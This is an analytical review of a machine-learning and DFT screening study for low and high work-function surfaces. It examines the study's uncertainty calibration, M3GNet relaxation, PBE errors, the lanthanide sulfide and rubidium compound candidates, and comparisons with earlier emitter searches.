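In *Uncertainty-aware active learning reveals reliability limits in lead-free halide perovskite screening*, Yu (2026) used uncertainty to choose which potential solar-cell materials to calculate more accurately. Yu studied 1,117 compounds with an ensemble of 15 models, most of them random forests. The models predicted band gaps calculated with PBE, and the standard deviation of their predictions served as the uncertainty. Yu kept compounds with an uncertainty between 0.05 and 0.50 eV. This removed compounds whose predictions varied widely, as well as those whose predictions were nearly identical, because another calculation would add little for the latter. Among the remaining compounds, Yu prioritized those with moderate or high uncertainty and plausible properties.

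Yu did not rescale the uncertainties, and they may well be too small. The ensemble's RMS error on test data was 0.625 eV, larger than the highest uncertainty allowed in the window. That error is about 0.62 times the spread of the data, so the ensemble as a whole would not have met the limit that Meng and colleagues set for their predictions. The error bars in the work function search are better tested, and its model is far more accurate at its own task.

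Yu did take one step that the work function search lacks. PBE underestimates band gaps, so Yu fitted a line between calculated and measured gaps for 20 known compounds and used it to put the predictions on an experimental scale:

E_exp = 0.885 E_PBE + 0.966 eV.

Meng and colleagues calibrated their error bars only against PBE work functions. An error bar of 0.1 eV therefore shows how far a prediction is likely to be from the PBE value, and does not include the difference between PBE and measured values. For the elements, that difference averaged 0.30 eV in the comparison by Tran and colleagues.

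Yu's treatment of uncertain cases could also be useful for work functions. Between 0.2 and 0.5 million surfaces failed the domain check. Running DFT on a random 1,000 of them would take about 7,500 core-hours at the rate for the original training data, less than 2% of the core-hours used for that dataset. The results would show whether the forest's predictions for the rejected surfaces are unreliable, and would add training examples for the next forest in regions where this one has too few.

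## How many predictions survived more exact calculations?

Meng and colleagues followed up on about 20,400 surfaces that the random forest predicted would have extreme work functions, and DFT confirmed 436 of them. The team first let the top atoms of each surface move to more realistic positions. They then ran the forest again on the shifted surfaces, discarded those whose predicted work functions were no longer extreme enough, and ran DFT on the remaining 1,520.

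| | GNoME, low | Alexandria, low | GNoME, high | Alexandria, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for relaxation | 6,300 (below 2.5 eV) | 5,000 (below 2.2 eV) | 4,100 (above 5.8 eV) | 5,000 (above 5.6 eV) |
| Still past the threshold afterwards | 3,400 (2.5 eV) | 3,500 (2.5 eV) | 377 (5.8 eV) | 1,500 (5.6 eV) |
| Sent to DFT | 383 (2.2 eV) | 322 (2.0 eV) | 377 (5.8 eV) | 438 (5.8 eV) |

These thresholds come from the paper's results section, but the methods section describes the first row as roughly 10,000 surfaces below 2.2 eV and 10,000 above 5.8 eV. Those limits match the results section's thresholds only for Alexandria's low surfaces and GNoME's high ones, so anyone repeating the search would have to check the team's code.

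### Letting the top atoms move

In a real crystal, the atoms near a fresh cut shift because the forces on them no longer balance. To simulate this, a program computes the force on each atom, moves the atoms slightly in the direction of the forces, and repeats until the forces nearly vanish. With DFT, each step takes a full calculation. Meng and colleagues used M3GNet instead.

Chen and Ong (2022), in *A Universal Graph Deep Learning Interatomic Potential for the Periodic Table*, introduced this potential. It is a graph network that estimates the energy of a group of atoms from the distances between neighbours and the angles between bonds. The force on an atom is the downhill slope of that energy:

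F = −∂E/∂x,

where x is the atom's position. Chen and Ong trained the network on 187,687 snapshots from DFT relaxations of 62,783 compounds in the Materials Project. They then tested it on 3,140 other crystals. Before relaxation, half of these had volumes more than 2.4% away from the DFT result. After relaxation with M3GNet, the figure was 0.6%.

Meng and colleagues let the highest third of the atoms in each slab move and held the rest fixed to represent the solid crystal underneath. They stopped moving the atoms when the largest force on any of them was below 0.05 eV per ångström. M3GNet's average force error in Chen and Ong's tests was 0.072 eV per ångström, although half of the errors were below 0.033. The stopping threshold is therefore smaller than M3GNet's average error, and some atoms will have settled slightly away from where DFT would put them.

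### Why the high values fell further

After relaxation, the predicted work functions of the high surfaces typically fell by 0.5 to 0.6 eV, while those of the low surfaces mostly moved by about 0.2 eV in either direction. These are differences between two predictions by the forest, not DFT results. But they agree well with the shifts that Schindler and colleagues found when they relaxed extreme surfaces with DFT (a fall of 0.62 eV and a rise of 0.20 eV).

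The surface dipole explains the direction of the shifts. A surface with a high work function usually has small, negatively charged atoms on top, and a simple cut can leave them too far out. When they sink towards the layer below, the two sheets of charge come closer together and the dipole shrinks. If each patch of area A has one top atom with charge −qe, and that atom sinks by Δd, the work function falls by

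ΔΦ = e²qΔd/(ε₀A) (in joules; dividing by e gives eV).

If the top atoms carry a negative charge of 0.3 electrons per 0.1 square nanometres, sinking by a tenth of an ångström lowers the work function by 0.54 eV. Other electrons would rearrange and cancel part of this change, but even such a small movement can have a substantial effect. On a surface with a low work function, the top atoms are positive, so sinking raises the work function. These are mostly large metal atoms such as rubidium or lanthanum, and cutting the crystal is probably less likely to leave them far above the next layer.

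Such movements change the random forest's geometric descriptors and may sometimes change its other descriptors more abruptly. If a sulfur atom sinks until it is nearly level with the lanthanum beneath it, the two layers count as one, and the most influential descriptor, the lowest electronegativity in the top layer, drops from 2.6 to 1.1.

A fall of 0.5 to 0.6 eV takes most of the surfaces with high work functions below the threshold, because far more surfaces lie just above it than well above it. A surface has to start above 6.35 eV to stay above 5.8 eV after losing 0.55 eV. Only 9% of the high-work-function surfaces picked from GNoME stayed above their threshold, compared with 30% of those from Alexandria.

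The team selected Alexandria surfaces with predicted work functions below 2.2 eV and kept those that came out at up to 2.5 eV in the more exact calculations. The share kept, 70%, appears to be the highest of any group, but the looser cutoff helped. Each of the 1,500 surfaces that failed must have risen by more than 0.3 eV. Although the typical shift was 0.2 eV, a large minority of surfaces changed much more.

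### One DFT calculation for each surface

The team ran a single static DFT calculation on each of the 1,520 surfaces, solving for the electrons while keeping the atoms where M3GNet had put them. They used VASP, a widely used DFT program, with the PBE approximation. VASP describes the electrons as sums of waves, and the team included waves with energies up to 520 eV. Each calculation ran until the total energy changed by less than a millionth of an electronvolt between iterations. Both numerical settings are standard and unlikely to be the main source of error.

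Of the 705 low candidates, 209 (30%) had a work function below 2.0 eV. Of the 815 high candidates, 227 (28%) had a work function above 6.0 eV. Random picks would have done far worse, because in a bell curve with the mean and spread of the training data, only 1.3% of surfaces lie below 2.0 eV and 0.8% above 6.0 eV.

The yields would have been higher if the thresholds for entering DFT had matched those for the final list. A GNoME surface could enter with a prediction of 2.2 eV but needed a DFT value below 2.0 eV, so it passed only if the forest's prediction was more than 0.2 eV too high. Similarly, high candidates predicted to be between 5.8 and 6.0 eV passed only if the prediction was too low. Including such surfaces takes extra calculations but finds good surfaces that a stricter cut-off would miss.

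Alexandria's low candidates all had predictions of 2.0 eV or less. Meng and colleagues report that the forest's errors at the low end were roughly symmetric around zero. If that holds for Alexandria's candidates alone, at least half of the 322, or about 161, should have passed. That would leave fewer than 50 successes among GNoME's 383. The paper does not give the split, but nine of the ten lowest work functions it lists are from Alexandria.

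The thresholds probably also excluded many good surfaces. After relaxation, about 6,200 candidates for a low work function were still predicted at 2.5 eV or less but were not calculated with DFT. If the RMS error is 0.19 eV, as in random cross-validation, a surface predicted at 2.3 eV has about a 6% chance of actually being below 2.0 eV. If the average chance for the whole group were only 3%, it would contain about 190 more surfaces below 2.0 eV, nearly as many as the search found.

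### The most extreme predictions tend to be too extreme

Any search that keeps the highest predictions also keeps some surfaces whose predictions are too high by chance. Suppose 1,000 surfaces have a true work function of 5.6 eV and 100 have one of 6.0 eV, and a model predicts them with random errors of about 0.2 eV. A cut-off at 5.8 eV would select 159 surfaces from the first group (16%) and 84 from the second (84%). About two-thirds of the selected surfaces would then have true work functions below the cut-off, even though the model is unbiased.

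The DFT results at the high end fit this pattern. The forest predicted some work functions well above the DFT value, so the differences between DFT and the forest have a tail on the negative side. The low end has no such tail, possibly because forests also pull extreme values towards the middle of their training data. This works against the selection effect and may have cancelled it there.

The training data may also explain the high tail. The forest may have learned from unrelaxed surfaces that small negative atoms on top go with very high work functions, and then applied this to relaxed surfaces where those atoms have sunk back. DFT calculations on a random sample of relaxed surfaces, including ones with ordinary predictions, would help separate the two causes, because a bias from the training data would remain in such a sample but the selection effect would not.

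The mismatch between training on unrelaxed surfaces and predicting relaxed ones also matters for the surfaces that never reached DFT, because the forest's second round of predictions removed more than 90% of the candidates. Relaxation changes the spacing between layers, so some relaxed surfaces may no longer resemble the training data. The paper does not mention repeating the domain check on them. The DFT comparison is somewhat reassuring because it tested predictions for relaxed surfaces, but it covers only those that stayed extreme.

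In the last step, the team kept only surfaces with DFT work functions below 2.0 eV, which again favoured those whose values were too low because of errors in the geometry or in PBE. A more accurate calculation would probably slightly raise the work functions of many of the 209 surfaces, even if the method has no general bias.

### Did the error bars hold?

Meng and colleagues report that predictions agreed with DFT within their error bars for 79% of the surfaces with low work functions and 81% of those with high ones, and they describe this as high prediction confidence. Correctly sized error bars of one standard deviation should cover about 68% of the points, so these figures look better than expected.

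But the team also gave every DFT value a bar of its own, fixed at ±0.1 eV on the basis of experience. If the two bars combine like independent errors, the total is

σ_total = √(σ_cal² + (0.1 eV)²).

With a calibrated error bar of 0.13 eV, the combined error bar is 0.16 eV, and about 79% of points should fall inside it. The reported agreement is then roughly what correct error bars would give, though it is unclear whether the authors combined them this way. The extra error bar is also hard to justify, because they had already fitted the forest's error bars to its differences from DFT values, and those differences include any random scatter in DFT.

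A prediction can agree with DFT within the error bars even when the surface fails the threshold. For example, a surface predicted at 1.95 eV with a DFT value of 2.05 eV would count as agreeing but still miss the list. So about 80% of the predictions can agree with DFT while only about 29% of the candidates pass.

### How well does M3GNet handle surfaces?

M3GNet was trained on crystals without surfaces, so slabs are outside its training data. *Performance Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Focassio, Freitas and Schleder, 2024) tested it and two other potentials, CHGNet and MACE, on 1,497 surfaces of 73 elements. The test compared surface energies, the energy needed to create a given area of surface. M3GNet was the least accurate, and all three potentials mostly gave values that were too low. Boron was among the elements with frequent large errors, which is a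 concern because several of the highest work functions in the new search belong to surfaces with boron on top.

In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) found the same bias on 147 surfaces and traced it to the training data. Most snapshots in those data come from the end stages of relaxations, where the atoms are near their resting places and the forces are small. The potentials therefore predict an energy landscape that is too flat elsewhere, which Deng and colleagues call softening. In more than 90% of the 1,000 compounds they tested, the potentials' forces on displaced atoms were systematically weaker than those from DFT. A simple correction based on a single DFT calculation removed much of the error.

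Softening may do less harm in this search than in those tests, because the search used M3GNet only to position the atoms and calculated the work function with DFT. If M3GNet's forces were all 20% too weak, they would still be zero at the right positions. The relaxation would only stop slightly early, when the true forces were up to 0.063 instead of 0.05 eV per ångström. In practice, the errors also vary from atom to atom. If an atom is held with a stiffness of 3 eV per square ångström, a force error of 0.072 eV per ångström displaces it by 0.024 ångströms. With the charge and area used above, this shifts the work function by about 0.13 eV. That is a rough upper estimate for a typical force error, and errors at surfaces may well be larger than the average for whole crystals.

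Newer potentials are much better at surface energies. In *Assessing the Transferability of General-Purpose Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Heterogeneous Catalysis*, Peuch, Whiteside and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on 321 transition metal surfaces. The average error was 4.6%, which they call a marked improvement over CHGNet and M3GNet. When they relaxed a set of clean slabs with these potentials, the atoms stayed close to their DFT positions.

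Those slabs were mostly simple metals. Mehdizadeh and Schindler (2025), in *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, tested 19 potentials on a wider range of compounds, taken from the same database of slabs as the forest's training data. The potentials predicted the energy needed to split the crystal, without relaxing the slabs. The best potentials had average errors below 6% and identified a material's most stable surface in about 87% of cases. Training data affected accuracy more than the potentials' design did. One network had a median error of 14.7% when trained on data from ordinary relaxations, and 2.9% when its training data included strongly distorted crystals.

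The remaining errors vary by element. For the potential that was best at identifying stable surfaces, Mehdizadeh and Schindler report average errors below 4% for the alkaline-earth metals from beryllium to strontium, but 27% for europium and 34% for caesium. Also in 2025, Tahmasbi, Knüpfer and colleagues compared five potentials on pure elements in *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems*. Most predicted the volumes of transition metals accurately but did notably worse on alkali and alkaline-earth metals. Atoms of these metals are common on surfaces with low work functions, so predictions from a newer potential would still need a DFT check.

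Using one would have taken little computing time, though. At the speeds Mehdizadeh and Schindler measured, 100 steps for each of 20,400 slabs would take about five hours on one graphics processor with a fast potential called GRACE, and about five days with the slower potential that was best at identifying stable surfaces.

The team may already have the data for a partial check, because a static DFT calculation can also give the forces on the atoms with little extra computation. Large forces would show which of the 436 surfaces M3GNet had relaxed badly, and the team could relax those again with DFT.

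### Surfaces that rebuild themselves

Besides relaxing, some surfaces reconstruct. Their atoms form a new pattern, often with a larger repeating unit than the crystal below, and some atoms may leave. On the (110) facets of gold, platinum and iridium, for example, every second row of surface atoms is missing.

The relaxation in this search could not find such patterns. It kept the number of atoms fixed and moved them only in directions that lowered the energy, so it could not cross a barrier to a more stable arrangement. The repeating unit also stayed the same size, which ruled out any pattern that repeats only every second or third unit. Symmetry can also keep an atom from moving. If an atom has identical neighbours to its left and right, the sideways forces on it cancel exactly, and the program leaves it in the middle even if it would be more stable on either side.

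When surface atoms rearrange, the work function of a pure metal usually changes only modestly. Tran and colleagues calculated the change for one such rearrangement, the missing-row pattern, and generally found a relatively small increase. The increase was largest in the three metals that actually form the pattern. The work function rises because the missing rows expose small strips of the densely packed (111) facet, which has a higher work function.

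The effect can be much larger in compounds with charged atoms. Meng and colleagues note that relaxation and reconstruction can change the work function of an oxide by whole electronvolts. Leaving out non-metals reduced this risk, but metallic compounds that contain sulfur, selenium or phosphorus may still reconstruct. Checking this requires a separate search for each surface, with larger repeating units and different numbers of atoms on top. Such searches are feasible for a few dozen candidates.

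### PBE compared with measurements

PBE tends to give work functions that are too low, even with the right geometry. Besides the 0.30 eV gap for single facets of the elements, Tran and colleagues found a 0.18 eV gap for ordinary samples made of many small crystals. For this comparison, they averaged the calculated work functions of each element's facets, weighted by how much of each facet a crystal should expose.

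They attribute part of the error to PBE's tendency to place atoms slightly too far apart, which weakens the influence of more distant neighbours. This matters most in metals such as tungsten, molybdenum and niobium, where some of the facets with the lowest work functions had the largest errors. The work functions of those facets are far above 2 eV, so the comparison is weak evidence of the size of the error at the extreme low end. LDA, an older approximation, came within 0.11 eV of the measurements on average, but only because several of its errors cancel.

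Lanthanum, which is common on the low list, had the largest gap between calculated and measured work functions of any element in the comparison for ordinary samples. The calculated value was 0.86 eV below the measurement that Tran and colleagues used. Another published measurement is 0.54 eV closer to the calculation, and contamination can change a measured work function by up to 0.5 eV, so much of the gap may come from experimental error.

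A bias of this size would matter a great deal for the low list because most of its surfaces are close to the threshold. The tenth-lowest work function is 1.68 eV, so the other 199 are between 1.68 and 2.0 eV. If PBE's values were 0.30 eV too low for the whole list, only the ten lowest surfaces and any others calculated below 1.70 eV would really be below 2.0 eV. Most of the rest would still be below 2.3 eV, which is very low for a metal.

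The high list is just as crowded near its threshold, with 217 of its 227 surfaces between 6.0 and 6.32 eV. The PBE bias would be harmless there. Errors in the geometry are a greater risk, because a top layer that M3GNet left 0.05 Å too far out could be enough to lift a surface over the 6.0 eV threshold.

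## Which surfaces were found, and how new are they?

The lowest work function in the study is 1.28 eV, for a surface of Rb₂CdIn₄Au₃ with rubidium on top. The highest is 7.00 eV, for a surface of As₄Er₂Ni₄SrTb with arsenic on top. Schindler and colleagues had already calculated more extreme values, 1.25 eV and 9.06 eV, for two simpler compounds. But the new search found 209 surfaces below 2.0 eV, compared with their 34.

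Meng and colleagues print the ten most extreme surfaces of each kind, including these:

| | Compound | Facet | Top atoms | Work function (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Rb₂CdIn₄Au₃ | (001) | Rb | 1.28 |
| | La₆NdS₈ | (110) | La, S | 1.50 |
| | RbIn₆Pt | (001) | Rb | 1.58 |
| | NaPr₃S₄ | (010) | Pr, S | 1.66 |
| High | As₄Er₂Ni₄SrTb | (001) | As | 7.00 |
| | DyEu₂Se₃ | (001) | Se | 6.66 |
| | Ba₂MnNbS₆ | (001) | S | 6.56 |
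| | Eu₂PSe | (001) | Se | 6.54 |

### Many entries, few families

The ten surfaces with the lowest work functions come from two chemical families. Three are indium-rich compounds with rubidium on top (Rb₂CdIn₄Au₃, RbIn₆Pt and RbIn₆Cu). The other seven are sulfides of lanthanum, praseodymium or both, some with a little neodymium or samarium.

Five of the seven sulfides have seven lanthanide atoms for every eight sulfur atoms: La₆NdS₈, La₆PrS₈, Pr₆SmS₈, Pr₆NdS₈ and La₄Pr₃S₈. This is close to the one-to-one ratio of lanthanum monosulfide, LaS, a compound chemists have known for decades. NaPr₃S₄ also has a one-to-one ratio if sodium counts as one of the metals, and so does La₅AsS₄ if the arsenic takes the place of a sulfur. All seven may therefore be versions of LaS or PrS with some atoms missing or replaced. The printed table gives no crystal structures, so the formulas are the only evidence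 for this.

Such families are easy to generate because lanthanides are so similar that one can usually replace another. La₆NdS₈ has one lanthanide in six positions and a different one in the seventh. With 14 non-radioactive lanthanides, the same arrangement allows 14 × 13 = 182 compounds. The work functions of the five seven-to-eight sulfides range from 1.50 to 1.68 eV. This 0.18 eV spread is smaller than PBE's typical error, so their order in the ranking means little.

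The high list is more varied, but it has near-duplicates too. Its other six entries are borides and phosphides with work functions between 6.32 and 6.44 eV. Two of them, EuZrP₂ and EuHfP₂, differ only in whether they contain zirconium or hafnium, which are among the most chemically similar elements. ZrTaB₃₂ and TmTaB₃₂ also differ in one metal.

The 209 low surfaces must therefore represent far fewer distinct kinds of compounds. Schindler and colleagues dealt with this by grouping compounds with the same structure but different elements into families. Their 34 low surfaces fall into 11 families, and their 56 high surfaces into 12. Grouping the new list the same way would give a fairer measure of its variety.

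### How the top atoms set the work function

The surface dipole explains most of the pattern. Top atoms that hold their electrons loosely lose some to the atoms beneath, which puts the positive side of the dipole on the outside and lowers the work function. Rubidium has an electronegativity of only 0.8, compared with 1.8 for indium and 2.5 for gold, so rubidium on top of a compound of indium and gold makes a large dipole in this direction.

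The surfaces on the high list have electron-attracting atoms on top. Sulfur and selenium have an electronegativity of about 2.6, phosphorus and arsenic about 2.2, and boron 2.0. The dipole depends on the difference in electronegativity between the top layer and the layers below it. Boron and arsenic are not extreme, but most of the metals in these compounds are much lower, at about 1.3 for zirconium and hafnium and 1.1 to 1.3 for the lanthanides.

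This is why the same elements can appear on both lists. Seven of the ten surfaces with the lowest work functions belong to compounds that contain lanthanides, as do seven of the ten with the highest. The lanthanides are in the top layer in the low group, but in the high group they are underneath a top layer of sulfur, selenium, phosphorus, arsenic or boron.

The sulfides on the low list need a further explanation because their top layers contain both lanthanides and sulfur. LaS has the rock-salt structure, so its (100) and (110) planes contain equal numbers of lanthanum and sulfur atoms. The charges in each plane cancel, and if the plane is flat, it has no dipole.

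The electrons left over after the atoms bond are probably part of the explanation. A lanthanide atom usually gives up three electrons and a sulfur atom takes two. In La₆NdS₈, the seven lanthanides give up 21 electrons and the eight sulfurs take 16, which leaves five. These occupy the bottom of a band formed mainly from the lanthanides' 5d states, well above the sulfur's filled states. Electrons there start closer to the vacuum level, so they need less energy to escape. The leftover electrons also make the compound a metal, so it passed the metals-only filter.

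The top layer may also be uneven. In a 2021 doctoral thesis from Wisconsin, *Searching for Innovative Thermionic Emitters and Understanding Their Work Functions*, Ma calculated that some mixtures of lanthanum hexaboride and barium hexaboride have lower work functions than either pure compound. Ma attributed this to rumpling, a small difference in height between atoms of the same layer, which creates a dipole with its positive side facing outwards.

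Even slight rumpling can lower the work function considerably. The (100) facet of LaS has one lanthanum atom per 0.17 square nanometres. If each has a charge of +1 and sits a tenth of an ångström above the sulfur atoms, the work function falls by about 1.1 eV, before the other electrons rearrange and cancel part of the change. Meng and colleagues do not report the heights of the atoms, so it is unclear how much rumpling contributes to their values.

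The training data had already shown the general trends, though the dominant elements differ somewhat. Among training surfaces with work functions below 2.0 eV, 49% have alkali or alkaline-earth metals in the top layer. Among those above 6.0 eV, 54% have carbon, oxygen or a halogen on top. In the new results, sulfur, selenium, phosphorus and the metalloids (elements such as boron and arsenic) stand out at the high end. This difference may be partly due to the domain check, which probably removed many surfaces rich in oxygen or fluorine.

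### Are lanthanide tops a new idea?

In their abstract, Meng and colleagues list lanthanide-rich tops among the "less conventional motifs" that the search uncovered. This is hard to defend as a description of the chemistry, because engineers have used the lanthanide compound lanthanum hexaboride (LaB₆) as an electron emitter for decades. It has a work function of around 2.5 eV, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Materials by design approach reveals lowered work function* describes it as widely used. Researchers have also made cathodes from cerium and praseodymium hexaborides.

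The Wisconsin group knew this work well. Ma's thesis includes systematic calculations of the work functions of rare-earth hexaborides and tetraborides (the rare earths are the lanthanides plus scandium and yttrium). John Booske was one of Ma's two advisers, and Ryan Jacobs was a mentor.

Lanthanide sulfides are an even closer precedent. A group at the University of Cincinnati has studied them as electron emitters since the 1990s, hoping to replace unstable caesium coatings. *Growth and characterization of rare-earth monosulfides for cold cathode applications* (Modukuru, Thachery and colleagues, 2001) lists room-temperature work functions of 1.05 eV for CeS, 1.14 eV for LaS, 1.26 eV for PrS and 1.36 eV for NdS. It also cites DFT calculations that gave 0.9 eV for LaS and 1.1 eV for NdS. All these values are below the 1.50 eV of the best sulfide in the new search.

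The older figures are doubtful, though. The room-temperature values were extrapolated from hot-sample measurements collected in a 1966 handbook. In those measurements the work function rose by a few thousandths of an eV per kelvin, whereas in ordinary metals it typically changes by only about 0.0001 eV per kelvin. Even at 0.002 eV per kelvin, extrapolating from 1,300 K down to 300 K lowers the work function by 2 eV. A surface listed at 1.14 eV would have measured about 3.1 eV when hot, so its listed value would be low almost entirely because of the extrapolation.

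Direct measurements have given mixed results. In *Rare-earth monosulfides as durable and efficient cold cathodes*, Cahay, Fairchild and colleagues (2011) measured a work function of 2.9 eV for a thin film of LaS with ultraviolet photoelectron spectroscopy. The best Kelvin probe reading on a solid pellet was 2.6 eV. But when they pulled electrons out of the films with an electric field, the current fitted a work function of 0.7 to 1 eV.

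Cahay and colleagues attribute the difference to the films' uneven structure. The films on silicon were about 60% amorphous, and they propose that most of the current came from tiny crystals with their (100) facets at the surface. Films on magnesium oxide had about seven times as many of these crystals per unit area and produced about seven times the current. Above a certain current, the low barrier disappeared permanently, and the fit then gave 2.8 eV.

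This supports the idea that a clean crystal facet of LaS has a much lower work function than an average piece of the material. The evidence is indirect, because a work function fitted to the current from a patchy surface can be misleading. Anyone who makes La₆NdS₈ would probably face similar difficulties, and an ordinary film of it might well measure closer to 3 eV than to 1.5 eV.

Both families in the new top ten have close relatives in an older list. Schindler and colleagues list the surfaces with low work functions from a previous version of their database, which included non-metals. One group has the rock-salt structure and includes compounds of lanthanum or praseodymium with sulfur or selenium, with both kinds of atom on top of the (100) and (110) facets. The lowest work function in that group is 1.76 eV, for potassium hydride, so those of the lanthanide compounds are no lower. Another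 group contains compounds of rubidium or barium with aluminium, gallium or indium, with rubidium on top of the (001) facet.

The authors' claim still has some merit. None of the 34 surfaces with low work functions in the final version of the earlier database has a lanthanide on top; barium, strontium and caesium are the most common. The new search found many sulfides with several lanthanides, and these can have work functions as low as 1.5 eV in PBE calculations.

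It is less clear how strongly lanthanides favour a low work function. Meng and colleagues show how often each type of element appears in the top layers of the extreme surfaces, and write that lanthanide-rich surfaces were significantly more likely to have a very low work function. A count among the extreme surfaces cannot establish this by itself, because lanthanides are common in both databases and one successful structure can appear many times with different lanthanides. We would also need to know what share of all 10.7 million surfaces have lanthanides in their top layers.

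The finding about phosphorus and the metalloids seems newer. Schindler and colleagues identified halogens, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulfur and selenium as the topmost atoms most often associated with a high work function. Their list did not include phosphorus, boron or arsenic. The dipole easily explains these surfaces in hindsight, but a chemist looking for a high work function would probably have started with fluorides and oxides.

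### The treatment of f-electrons and magnetism

Most lanthanide atoms have electrons in 4f states, which lie close to the nucleus and take little part in bonding. These electrons repel one another strongly, and PBE describes them poorly. It often places them near the Fermi level instead of well below it, which can shift the Fermi level and therefore the work function.

Two common remedies are to treat the 4f electrons as a fixed part of the atom's core and to add an energy term, usually called U, that pushes the filled and empty 4f states apart. Schindler and colleagues left the f-electrons out of their calculations for the training data. In their methods section, Meng and colleagues do not describe how they treated these electrons or mention magnetism. They have posted their data and code on Figshare and GitHub, where anyone checking the results can look for these settings.

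The choice matters little for lanthanum, which has no 4f electrons in its compounds, so the values for La₆NdS₈ and La₅AsS₄ are fairly safe from this problem. It matters more for praseodymium, and most for europium, which is in four of the ten surfaces with the highest work functions. Europium can give up either two or three electrons, and researchers who fix its 4f electrons in the core must decide in advance which.

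In Eu₂PSe, for example, phosphorus takes three electrons and selenium two, five in total. If each europium gives up two, the compound is one electron short, and the Fermi level lies among the tightly held states of the phosphorus and selenium. If each gives up three, there is one electron too many, which has to go into a much higher band. The work function should be much higher in the first case. In EuZrP₂ and EuHfP₂, two electrons from europium and four from the other metal supply exactly the six that the two phosphorus atoms take. Semiconductors usually have this balance, so these two compounds may not be metals.

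Magnetism raises a similar question for Ba₂MnNbS₆. Manganese usually has several unpaired electrons, and a calculation that allows for them splits its d states by spin direction, by up to a few electronvolts. A calculation that pairs all the electrons doesn't split the states and puts the Fermi level at a different energy. The high list therefore depends more on these unstated settings than the low list does.

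### Earlier searches and their records

Most earlier searches for low work functions looked at perovskite oxides, which have the formula ABO₃ and the same structure as strontium titanate.

| Search | Compounds at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two studies from 2016 | about 20 oxides | SrVO₃ at about 2 eV; BaZrO₃ at 0.82 eV |
| Ma | 2,913 perovskite oxides | seven candidates; BaMoO₃ at 1.1 eV |
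| Schindler and colleagues | 3,716 metallic compounds | 34 surfaces below 2 eV, lowest 1.25 eV (BaMoO₃); 56 above 7 eV, highest 9.06 eV (Ag₂F) |
| Liang and colleagues | 23,822 perovskite oxides | 27 stable oxides, with a target below 2.5 eV |
| Meng and colleagues | 5.5 million inorganic compounds | 209 surfaces below 2 eV, lowest 1.28 eV; 227 above 6 eV, highest 7.00 eV |

The lowest value in the table, 0.82 eV for BaZrO₃, cannot be compared directly with the others. BaZrO₃ is an insulator, so it would have failed the new study's metals-only filter, and it could supply a steady current only if added atoms provided extra electrons.

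Ma's search avoided most of the surface calculations. In a perovskite with the A atoms and oxygen on top, the oxygen's p states lie at a roughly constant depth below the vacuum level. If the Fermi level is far above those states, it must be close to the vacuum level, and the work function is low. For example, if the oxygen states average 7 eV below the vacuum level and 5.5 eV below the Fermi level, the work function is about 1.5 eV. The distance between the oxygen states and the Fermi level comes from a calculation on the crystal's interior, so Ma could estimate the work functions of all 2,913 compounds without building a slab for each.

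Ma then kept only compounds that would be stable in a working cathode and conduct electricity, and calculated their work functions with HSE. Perovskites with only a few electrons in the d states of the B atom had the lowest work functions. Vanadium in SrVO₃ has one such electron, and molybdenum in BaMoO₃ has two. These electrons occupy the bottom of a band high above the oxygen states, much as the spare electrons in the lanthanide sulfides lie high above the sulfur states.

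BaMoO₃ is the best-supported candidate in these searches. Schindler and colleagues found it independently, using PBE and a different selection method, and calculated a work function of 1.25 eV for the surface with barium and oxygen on top. They describe this as the lowest value yet calculated for an uncoated metal surface. Their record high, for Ag₂F with fluorine on top, is likewise a record only among calculated values for uncoated metal surfaces.

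BaMoO₃ is missing from the new study's ten lowest surfaces, although its published value of 1.25 eV would put it first. Four other compounds from the earlier list would also have made the top ten at their published values: CsScCl₃ (1.42 eV), SrFeO₂ (1.58 eV), SrN₂ (1.59 eV) and BaMgSi (1.65 eV). Meng and colleagues do not explain why these five are missing. They may have left out compounds already known as candidates, or some may have failed the filters for stability or metallic behaviour. The forest's predictions could also have changed too much after M3GNet moved the atoms. Counting how many of the 34 earlier surfaces the new procedure recovers would be a good test of how much it misses.

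Searching far more compounds did not lead to more extreme values, for several likely reasons. The random forest could not predict values beyond the range of its training data, and a new surface like Ag₂F was unlikely to pass the domain check. The additional compounds also seem to have fewer extreme surfaces. The team relaxed 6,300 GNoME surfaces with predicted work functions below 2.5 eV. If those were all the surfaces predicted to be that low, they made up only 0.1% of GNoME's 6.5 million surfaces, whereas a bell curve fitted to the training data would put about 5% below 2.5 eV. Many GNoME compounds contain four or five elements, and a top layer of mixed elements is less likely to have an extreme work function than one made of barium or fluorine alone.

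*Machine learning-guided discovery of stable low-work-function perovskite oxides* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had a narrower aim but went further, making and testing two compounds. A trained model and more precise calculations first reduced 23,822 single and double perovskites to 27. Of the two compounds the team made, Ba₂FeMoO₆ lasted 10,000 cycles as an electrode in a lithium-ion battery. The other, which the team writes as Ba₂TiWO₈, helped to make and break down ammonia when combined with ruthenium. These results are useful, but good performance in a battery or a catalyst does not confirm a calculated work function.

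The new list is therefore more valuable for its variety of materials than for its most extreme work functions. In a 2024 talk, Schindler noted that work functions below 2 eV typically require alkali coatings or conditions that do not last, so even a surface at 1.9 eV would be useful if it needed neither. Most of the leading candidates in earlier searches were oxides or compounds of barium, strontium and caesium. The new search adds indium-rich rubidium compounds and lanthanide sulfides containing several metals, which gives experimenters more options if the oxides are hard to make or keep clean.

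## Could these surfaces be made and used?

Meng and colleagues present their best surfaces as candidates for in-depth investigation, but they do not say which one a laboratory should try first. To use one as an electron emitter, a laboratory would have to make the compound, get the right layer of atoms on top, keep that layer clean and stop it from evaporating. The best-studied precedent is SrVO₃, an oxide that some of the same researchers proposed in 2016 based on calculations. Direct evidence of its low work function came eight years later.

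### The emitters to beat

Bare tungsten has a work function of about 4.5 eV and must be extremely hot to emit a large current, so engineers coat it. In a B-type dispenser cathode, a common emitter in high-power microwave tubes, a porous tungsten pellet holds barium, calcium and aluminium oxides in its pores. At operating temperature, barium spreads over the surface and forms a dipole layer with oxygen. Sheikh, Jacobs and colleagues (2023), in *Time-dependence of SrVO3 thermionic electron emission properties*, put the effective work function, the single value that best fits the current from the whole patchy surface, at about 2.1 eV. An M-type cathode adds a film of osmium, iridium, ruthenium or rhenium, which lowers the value to about 1.8 eV. The pellet continually replaces the barium that evaporates, and tubes of this kind run for 15 years or more on satellites.

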